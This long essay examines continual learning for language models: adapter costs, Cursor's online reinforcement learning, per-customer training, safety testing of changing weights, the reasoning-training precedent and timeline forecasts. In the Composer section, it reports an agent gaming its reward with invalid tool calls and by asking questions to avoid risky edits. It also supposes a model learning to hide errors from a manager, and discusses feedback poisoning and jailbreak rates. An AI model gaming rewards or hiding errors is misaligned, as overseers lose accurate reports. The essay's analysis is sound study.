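A frozen model is cheap to run because many users can share the same weights. To generate a token, the chips have to read all of the model's weights from memory. Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a server that reads 28 terabytes a second can generate at most 200 tokens a second for a single user. But it can use each read of the weights for many conversations at once, so with 64 users it could generate up to 12,800 tokens a second in total. In practice it would generate fewer, because it also has to read each user's KV cache.

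If each of the 64 users had a full private copy of the weights, the server would have to read all 64 copies to generate one token per user. Total output would fall back to 200 tokens a second, or about three per user, and the copies would need 9 terabytes of fast memory.

A low-rank adapter avoids most of this cost. One typical weight matrix in Llama 3 70B, W, is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, or 67 million in all. The adapter stores a change to that grid as the product of two thin matrices:

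W′ = W + BA

If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Adapters of this width for all the main matrices in the model's 80 layers take up about 0.41 gigabytes.

| Customers | One shared model | A full copy each | A shared model plus an adapter each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 140 GB | 140.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 140 GB | 140 TB | 554 GB |
| 1 million | 140 GB | 140,000 TB | 414 TB |

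With no memory set aside for caches, a 14-terabyte rack could hold full copies of the model for 100 customers or adapters for about 33,000. Adapters also slow the server down much less than full copies do. With 64 users, each with their own adapter, the server would read 140 gigabytes of shared weights and about 26 gigabytes of adapters for each round of tokens, and lose about a sixth of its speed. An adapter 16 times as wide could store a larger change and would still be only 6.6 gigabytes.

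Engram, a startup, trains adapters for individual teams and works with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its cofounder Dan Biderman says that this can save money too, because a trained model may need only 100 tokens to answer a question that would take a frontier model 100,000. Biderman is describing his own product, but the saving is plausible for a company whose staff keep asking about the same documents. He also says that Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, which is easiest to get with open models. Customers of a closed frontier model depend on its developer to offer the service.

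### How Cursor's Tab model learns

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves her cursor, and shows the prediction if it is confident enough. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

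0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training then follows the policy gradient:

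∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the probability the model gave that action. The update makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The formula holds only for actions by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 to 33 million in that time.

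The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. Tab seems mainly to have learned when to show nothing, which is useful to someone trying to concentrate but is a narrower achievement than learning to program better. Cursor compared two whole models, so its figures don't show how much of the difference came from the frequent updates.

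### Why one shared objective is easier

Every Tab user helps to teach the same skill, so even tiny improvements are measurable. To detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 30% to 31% by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 34,000 suggestions from each version of the model. Tab receives that many requests in under ten seconds. An accounts department that processes 300 invoices a week would need more than two years to collect that many for each version.

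Training a model for each customer's job also requires a reward suited to that job. A programmer shows right away whether a code suggestion is useful by pressing the Tab key or not, but a lawyer who accepts a contract clause may not regret it until there is a dispute. Engram's other cofounder, Jessy Lin, points out that companies may want the same task done differently, and that much of what they would teach a model is private.

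O'Neill and Partridge (2026) make a similar distinction in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*. They consider continual learning essentially solved for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, where companies already collect data and retrain. In their view, ten rounds of training on 100,000 examples each differ little from one round on a million. They call this "engineering, not research". An employee is harder to imitate because nobody can list all her tasks in advance, and because she may have to follow an instruction from then on after hearing it once.

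### Newer products that learn from use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

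Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, but they were measured on an agent's real work rather than on one-line suggestions.

Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor then began counting them as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. A single accounts department might not notice such a change, because a model that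 asks more questions can look careful.

Trajectory, another startup, comes closer to teaching a model a particular customer's work. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, a business connects an open model to its own applications, collects feedback, and has Trajectory retrain the model on that feedback. Harvey and the financial AI company Rogo are among its customers. Trajectory says its training brings their systems closer to the level of experienced lawyers and analysts, but UA.News reports no measurements.

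These models get new training every week, and MediaPost reports that Trajectory's goal is to update them every hour or after every interaction. Feedback often arrives after the model that produced the answer has changed. AI Engineer reports that Trajectory has extended SDPO to learn from such late feedback. SDPO made a model forget earlier subjects in tests by Wang and colleagues, so a year of weekly results would help show whether Trajectory's models forget too.

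Harvey and Rogo each serve many firms, so a model trained for either company still isn't learning a single department's job. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but it has not announced one.

### Keeping secrets apart

If the shipping company's invoices helped train weights that its competitors also used, a competitor might get the model to reveal what the company pays its suppliers. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default, so the records that could teach its models most about office work stay out of shared training unless a customer agrees.

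Giving each company its own adapter keeps companies' data apart, and the developer can delete the adapter when the customer leaves. But this doesn't protect secrets within a company. A document store can check whether the person asking may see the payroll file. An adapter trained on that file can't make that check, so the company would have to leave the file out or pay for separate adapters for different departments. If an employee asked the company to remove her data, the developer might have to go back to an earlier version of the adapter and repeat every later update without her data.

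Biderman would like workers to be able to take some of their models' skills to their next job without their old employer's confidential information. That would be hard with present methods. Lin says that Engram's training makes no real distinction between facts and skills, so an adapter that learned to close a company's books quickly might also contain the prices recorded in them.

### Poisoned feedback

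Transformer warned that malicious users could corrupt a model that learned from everyone's feedback. A private adapter confines the damage to one company but makes it easier to cause, because each user supplies more of the feedback. A dishonest clerk who approves ten fake invoices out of 300 controls 3% of a week's feedback, whereas ten dishonest programmers would have practically no effect on a Tab update. Better sample efficiency would increase this risk, because a model that can learn a supplier's habits from one email can also be misled by a single false one.

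Developers can limit how much any one person influences an update, and they can keep old versions to return to. But a company may not discover the clerk's fraud until an audit six months later. Going back to a clean version would then mean losing about 26 weekly updates, unless the developer knows what went into each one and can repeat them without the clerk's approvals. Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, which introduces a talk by Trajectory's cofounder Arjun Karanam, includes full traceability among the goals for companies that want their agents to learn. If the agent stored what it learned in written notes instead of its weights, somebody could find the false entry and delete it.

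### Moving what a model has learned to its successor

An adapter stores changes to one particular set of weights. If the developer replaces W with the weights of a new model, adding the old BA makes no sense, and the matrices may not even be the same size. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Kimi K2.5, which postpones this problem until Cursor switches to another base model.

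The developer could train a new adapter on the customer's saved records, but it would then have to keep sensitive material for as long as the customer stayed. It could instead use the old customised model to train the new one, though this might also pass on the old model's mistakes. With a new release every few months, retraining would become a routine expense. That is a disadvantage compared with notes, but the retraining doesn't require a scientific advance.

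### Testing a model that won't stay the same

If a model keeps learning after deployment, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid, because they were run on a somewhat different model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point at Davos in January 2026, as Transformer reported. She said that students of machine learning are taught that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin".

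Testing is harder when each customer has private weights, because a developer with 1,000 customers and weekly updates would produce 52,000 versions a year. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that automatic tests can keep up with frequent releases of one model, but a careful study of dangerous capabilities may take experts weeks. Developers will probably compromise by running quick tests on every version and thorough ones on a sample.

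Quick tests can miss a slow decline. Suppose each weekly update lowers the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer allows a drop of 0.5 points from the previous version. Every update would pass, yet the model would lose 5.2 points in a year. Comparing each version with the original would catch this decline, but not changes in behaviour that no test covers. If a manager gave better feedback on reports that contained no errors, a model might learn to hide its errors from her, and standard tests would probably not include her department's reports.

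Human approval is another possible safeguard. The Rio Times reports that the researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve every model made this way. That person would still need to know what to look for, because nobody can read a list of changed weights like a page of notes.

In a New York Times interview on 12 February 2026, Ross Douthat asked Amodei whether agents' alignment, or how well their goals match what people intend, would last once they learned more continuously. Amodei replied that fixed weights make alignment easier today because millions of copies behave like the same person. Continual learning, he said, "would introduce all these new alignment problems". He doubted that it was necessarily needed and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe, perhaps under an international agreement, though he was sceptical about that too. New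 Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) also discusses the interview.

He also sees a good chance of a solution within a year or two, so Anthropic might know how to build such a model before it is willing to release one. But a remark in an interview isn't company policy, and Anthropic could lose business to competitors if it waits. Cursor and Trajectory have already gone ahead with narrower products. Lambert worries about these commercial incentives. Transformer quotes his warning that a fast, personal feedback loop to a company's AI could lead to dystopian outcomes. He says he would rather companies did not offer the public continual learning on the present path.

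### How much of this is ordinary engineering

Running a model whose weights keep changing is mostly ordinary engineering. O'Neill and Partridge, whose employer sells this kind of infrastructure, say a company with thousands of specialised models has to serve them efficiently, send each request to the right one, update them without downtime, compare versions, and return to an earlier version when something breaks. Cursor already does much of this for one model at a time, and adapters reduce memory use enough to make serving many practical. Lin expects that research breakthroughs will also be necessary, but the ones she describes mostly concern how a model learns from ambiguous feedback, which this section assumes works.

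Safety testing is the main exception. Nobody has shown how to establish that thousands of private, changing models are still safe. That requires better evaluation methods, which neither more servers nor a replacement for the language model would provide. A network that changed its weights with every token would be harder to check than one updated weekly, because developers would have no chance to test each change before the model used it.

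## What reasoning-focused training suggests about the difficulty

Nobody has yet shown a frontier model getting steadily better at one customer's job through weight updates, so any estimate of how hard this will be is partly a guess. Reasoning was a similar problem, and its history can improve the guess. OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got large gains in reasoning from ordinary pretrained language models by changing the training. Until 2024, many researchers had thought that language models could not really reason and that some other kind of system would have to do it.

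### What people believed before September 2024

Yann LeCun's objection was mathematical. In talks in 2023, he supposed that every token a model writes has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance. LeCun thought fixing this would require a major redesign.

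Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tested whether language models could plan tasks such as rearranging stacks of blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), he and his colleagues reported that GPT-4's plans worked only about 12% of the time. He argued that language models can't plan or check their own work, and should suggest ideas to other software that can. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues traced many mistakes to the models' training in predicting text. They found that GPT-4 did worse on simple tasks when the right answer was an unlikely string of words.

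Test results at the time supported them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems. Letting it answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score only to 13.4%.

### What researchers had already tried

Researchers found in 2022 that models do better at arithmetic and logic when prompted to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Several groups then tried to train or guide that reasoning.

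STaR (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, had a model write out its reasoning for a set of questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. When the model got a question wrong, STaR gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. The process was then repeated with the improved model. This was close to the method that later worked for training models to reason.

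Others scored the individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions and trained a second model, called a process reward model, to predict them. It could pick out a good solution from many attempts. A third group of methods borrowed tree search from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The language model proposes several next steps, estimates which are promising, and explores those further. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), this raised GPT-4's success at a number puzzle from 4% to 74%.

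### What worked in o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. OpenAI said that o1 would place among the top 500 US students on the AIME and that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught it to use its chain of thought productively, but gave few other details. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) notes that users could see how many tokens o1 used for thinking but not the tokens themselves.

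Outsiders trying to reproduce o1 mostly guessed that it needed something more elaborate. *OpenR* (2024) combined reinforcement learning with scores for individual steps. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) made search a main component of its roadmap and said that o1 could drive "two paradigm shifts", towards reinforcement learning and towards using more computing power when a model answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method that needed neither. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained an experimental model called R1-Zero:

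1. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. In each training step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. It wrote 16 answers to each, or 512 in all, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.
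3. A program scored the answers. It gave one reward for a correct final result, which it checked against a known solution or by running the code, and another for following the template. Nothing judged the reasoning itself.
4. GRPO, the method described earlier, compared the 16 answers to each question and updated the weights. Two safeguards kept the model from changing too much at once.
5. The updated model received new questions, and the process repeated for 10,400 steps.

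During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, because 71.0% was the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.) The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and both the length and the scores jumped.

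R1-Zero had started to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples. At one stage it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when going back over its reasoning. LeCun's formula goes wrong here because it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. R1, the finished model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, solved 61.8% of 366 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. With e, the error rate per token, at 0.1%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.015% for answers of that length.

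The other sceptics were partly right. Kambhampati's group found that o1-preview solved about 98% of the group's standard block puzzles, but only about 53% when the same puzzles used misleading names for the objects and moves. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* found that o1 far outperformed earlier models on many of McCoy's tasks, but still did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text. By late 2026, reasoning models were working on research mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

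### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning, and more trouble deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels were too expensive at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Tree search failed for other reasons. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can choose from more than 100,000 tokens at each step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, and the model sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to rate partial answers, and DeepSeek couldn't train that model well enough for the two to keep improving each other.

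*DeepSeek-R1* cautions that these failures don't show the methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since put tree search back into RLVR. Its search can branch every 256 tokens up to a total of 16,384, so a single path can have about 64 branching points. The methods researchers expected to need therefore turned out to be optional, though they may still be useful.

The recipe failed on small models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. These wrote longer answers but started repeating themselves, and they made no meaningful progress on the AIME. The recipe worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

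The starting model matters because training reinforces successful attempts. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 93% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, all 16 attempts will fail 98% of the time, and when they do, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

### The argument from precedent

People who are optimistic about continual learning often use this history in an argument like the following:

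1. Reasoning seemed to need a breakthrough.
2. It yielded to a simple recipe applied to a strong pretrained model.
3. Continual learning is similar in the ways that matter.
4. So continual learning will probably yield too.

Amodei's remark that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems" comes from an argument of this kind. He made it on the Big Technology Podcast, in an episode that premiered on 30 July 2025, though Transformer dates it to August. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), the host, Alex Kantrowitz, had read him Patel's complaint that models are stuck with the abilities they had at release.

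Amodei replied that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but "turned out just to be RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which the model can write things down. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was another such problem, though Transformer's version of the quotation leaves out the "maybe". He expected "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve it.

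He didn't say what the evidence was, but he mentioned two possible routes. The first was longer context. He said the only obstacle to a context of 100 million words was the difficulty of running such a model. The largest context windows on sale in early 2026 were still far smaller, so that difficulty was substantial. The second was a pair of training loops, an inner one that learns within one episode and an outer one that learns across many. This is a reasonable idea, and the scheme for training a model to write notes has the same structure, but he reported no results.

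Anthropic may well have had results it didn't want to publish. In the same interview, Amodei twice declined to say why Claude was so good at programming. But his company benefits when customers and investors believe its present approach has no serious limits. Without published results, his remark is mostly evidence that the head of a leading lab found the precedent persuasive.

He was also probably less surprised by reasoning than his "we thought" suggests. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he described a 2017 document of his, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, good data and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. His examples of such an objective already included reinforcement learning towards a goal. So expert opinion was divided before o1, as it is about continual learning now. The precedent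 shows only that one group of confident sceptics was wrong, not that the whole field misjudged the problem.

### How simple the recipe was

R1-Zero's training method is easy to describe, but making it succeed took a lot of work and computing power. The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek also had to discover that the method didn't work with small models.

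R1-Zero also needed more work. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% for following instructions, below the base model's 58.6%. To make R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning again, fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Most of this extra work went into making the model pleasant and broadly useful. R1 scored 83.3% for following instructions, but its 79.8% on the AIME was barely better than R1-Zero's score.

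Further gains may also require much more computing power. Amodei told Patel that scores on a wide range of tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time raises scores by about the same amount. Patel has objected that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for this kind of training. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who inferred from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning might need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain similar to that between one GPT generation and the next.

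Reasoning was still a step 2 change on the four-step scale, and other companies soon had reasoning models of their own, so it isn't a counterexample. But if continual learning follows the same path, it will probably also take a lot of failed work, and the first working version will have obvious faults.

### Whether the training created the ability or drew it out

Reasoning may have yielded so quickly because the base models could already do it, only rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

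1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has just two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but causes it to give up on the approach that occasionally solved the other:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average for 1 attempt | Average for 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model looks 20 times better with one attempt and much worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models matched and then surpassed them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

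Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. The researchers also found that a base model was fairly likely to produce the reasoning its trained version used. They concluded that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. In their tests, only distillation from a stronger model added new kinds.

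*DeepSeek-R1* gives some support to both sides. It describes R1-Zero's strategies as emerging from training, but also says that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematical and programming text, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether the method needed those answers, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. So the method doesn't depend on copying a reasoning model, but Qwen2-Math had learned from many solutions written by people.

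Later work suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes partly from the training method. Andre He and colleagues, in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), showed that GRPO tends to reinforce correct answers that were already common and neglect rare ones. By giving rare correct answers a larger reward, they got better results when the model had many attempts at each problem. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems and reported that it could solve some tasks on which the starting model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve, so by the time the model reaches harder ones, its chance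 of solving them may no longer be close to zero.

The evidence therefore suggests that short training on a narrow set of problems mostly draws out abilities the model already has, while longer training on a well-chosen sequence of problems can probably add new ones. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and today's frontier models are trained on a far larger scale, so we can't infer from them how much of a frontier model's reasoning ability was added by such training.

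For a user, drawing out an ability the model rarely shows can be almost as useful as creating a new one. GPT-4o's 64 attempts on the AIME were of little use because a user without an answer key can't tell which is correct.

But the distinction affects how far the precedent applies to continual learning. If reasoning training worked because the internet is full of worked solutions, we should ask whether pretrained models have a similar latent skill at learning on the job. They may have it for keeping notes, since people have written many manuals, diaries and handover documents, and models already write passable notes without special training. Text about gradually acquiring a tacit skill is much scarcer. And a language model can't have learned from people how to decide on changes to its own weights, because people have never done this.

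Self-distillation partly avoids this difficulty, because the model can learn things from the week's record that it would never have produced through repeated attempts, such as a supplier's new bank account number. But it still has to understand the record first.

### Where continual learning differs

Mathematics was an unusually convenient subject for reinforcement learning:

| | Reasoning in R1-Zero's training | Learning a job in one accounts department |
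|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | A program checks the answer at once | An audit may find the mistake months later |
| Repeating the work | 16 attempts at every question | Each week happens once |
| Amount of practice | About 5.3 million answers | 300 invoices a week |
| Measuring progress | Established exams, with new questions every year | Several new benchmarks that measure different things |
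| Who benefits | Every user | Mostly one customer |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can check and a model can rarely guess. There is a new exam every year, which makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on the problems. DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 exam, which came out after the model was trained, and R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1. Continual learning has no equivalent benchmark that everyone accepts. A lab can make progress without a public benchmark, but it will find it harder to tell which ideas are working.

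Slow checking limited DeepSeek's gains in software engineering. The company did little reinforcement learning in that area because each evaluation took too long. On a test of fixing real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

That obstacle proved temporary. In July 2025, Amodei said that the best scores on SWE-bench, a test of the same kind, had risen from about 3% to 72–80% in 18 months. Researchers have since questioned the benchmark, but few programmers would deny that models got much better at programming. Labs had made programming tasks easier to check and repeat.

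Labs could try something similar with learning by building many simulated workplaces, each with its own suppliers and unwritten rules, and rewarding a model for doing the later tasks better than the earlier ones. Every attempt could start from the same point, and a program could score it. The model would then be practising how to learn, a skill that would benefit every customer. The precedent applies best to this form of continual learning. It would mainly improve how a model uses its context and notes, since this training would happen before release and the model's weights would stay fixed afterwards.

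Reasoning-focused training is a weaker precedent for updating weights separately for each customer. The developer would have to derive each update from a few hundred examples, without a reliable score, and avoid damaging the model's other abilities. R1-Zero's instruction-following score fell 12 points while it was learning mathematics, and DeepSeek repaired the loss with more training on general data. Repeating that repair every week for every customer would be much more expensive.

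R1-Zero's recipe failed on small models before it worked on large ones, and self-distillation also works better on larger models. Academic experiments with small models, including much of the older research on forgetting, could therefore make continual learning look harder than it is for a frontier lab.

### Two slower precedents

Patel thinks in-context learning is a better comparison. In his December 2025 essay, he wrote that nobody solved it on a particular day. The ability has kept improving since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo's held 128,000 in 2023, and within a year or so Google was offering more than a million.

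He expects continual learning to develop in the same way. Once a lab releases a crude first version, other labs will work out the method by using it, then copy and improve it. The development of reasoning models supports this part of his prediction. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. OpenAI had already begun outside testing of o3, an improved version, in December, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

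In-context learning was a by-product of making models larger, while reasoning improved sharply once companies trained for it directly. Continual learning with notes has so far looked more like in-context learning, since performance on Earthborne Rangers improved as models got better in general. It could still improve suddenly if a lab finds a good way to train for it.

Patel also points out that people keep changing their minds about which abilities a machine would need to do most office work. Researchers once thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples, or reasoning would be enough, but models made great progress on all three and still couldn't do most of that work. In a few years, people might similarly announce that continual learning has been solved, and then notice that the model still can't run an accounts department.

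Computer use is the other slow case. Its results are easy to check, so by the reasoning precedent it should have improved quickly. Patel says it didn't because tasks on live websites are hard to repeat, models see far less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

Amodei sees the same history as fairly fast progress. He told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter, though he wasn't sure of the first figure. R1-Zero made a slightly larger gain on the AIME in a single training run.

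Learning a job resembles computer use more than it resembles mathematics, because the model has to deal with people and systems that can't be reset to the same starting point. If computer use is the right guide, we should expect engineering to bring steady improvement over several years, with a lot of labour spent on building realistic practice environments.

### Problems that did not fall

People remember that reasoning once looked impossible and turned out not to be. They are less likely to remember a problem that looked difficult in 2015 and is still difficult, because nothing has happened to draw attention to it. Suppose ten problems once seemed fundamental, and larger models and better training have since solved six. Someone who remembers all six successes but only one of the four failures will think 86% of such problems get solved, when the real figure is 60%.

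One of the failures is weak resistance to deliberate attack. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it. Language models have a related weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, without an outside filter, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 17.6% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek didn't train R1 to resist jailbreaks the way it trained it to do mathematics, so this isn't a fair test of what reinforcement learning could achieve. But the results do show that a large gain on one old problem can leave another untouched or make it worse.

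Robots are another example. Patel notes that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet companies still have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry. The robots seem unable to learn a new task quickly from a little experience, which is a problem for optimists.

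Sceptics also have a selection problem, because a list of the problems that still look fundamental today leaves out the ones software already handles well. People stop thinking of a problem as hard once software can do it well. Researchers spent decades on translation and on working out what a pronoun refers to, and large language models now do both well enough that hardly anyone mentions them.

Amodei says that apparent obstacles in AI keep turning out to be easier than they look, but a fair success rate would require a list of obstacles made in advance. He doesn't offer one, and neither do most people on the other side. Without such a list, the direct evidence about notes, forgetting and self-distillation should count for more than the precedent. The precedent is still a good reason not to treat the lack of a working method today as proof that the language model must be replaced.

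## From difficulty to dates

Someone who thinks continual learning needs only a new training recipe will usually expect it sooner than someone who thinks developers have to replace the language model. To turn either view into a date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how often advances of that size occur. They can't get that rate from the history of reasoning-focused training, because it is a single case.

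### How long until another transformer

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate a rate in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he responds to people who say that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument but denies that this makes AGI distant.

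Alexander asks how far back researchers would have to go to find the common ancestor of today's models and AGI. LeCun and Gary Marcus, another well-known critic, usually say the field went wrong with the transformer, then nine years old. If the next advance had to be as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, researchers would have to go back 16 years.

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here it applies to the wait for the next big advance. One way to write the rule is that, after a wait of a years, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

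P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

This follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole wait. The chance of still waiting, a/(a + t), is 1/2 at the median, which gives t = a. At the 25th percentile, there is a one-in-four chance that the advance has come by then, so the chance of still waiting is 3/4, which gives t = a/3.

For the transformer, a is 9, so the median wait is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For deep learning, the corresponding figures are 16 years and a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance of this size should expect a 25% chance of that advance within three to five years, which is about as soon as many people expect language models to reach AGI without one.

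The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Alexander's argument is a good reply to someone who is sure that AGI is far away, but it doesn't justify being sure that AGI is near.

He doesn't apply the rule to continual learning itself, but the calculation is easy. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, 37 years before his essay:

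| Where the clock starts | Years by 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
| First description of forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 7.5% |

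Someone who expects a new recipe like o1's would count from 2024, and someone who expects a new architecture would count from 2017. The choice of row is a judgement about difficulty, and it changes the estimated chance of success within three years by a factor of eight. The last row measures how long a problem has gone unsolved, whereas the others measure the time since the last advance. It may understate the chance of success, because researchers spent most of those 37 years on tiny networks, and Lampinen argues that scale and pretraining have since reduced forgetting substantially. But Transformer reports that forgetting is no less inevitable in modern language models and may be worse in larger ones.

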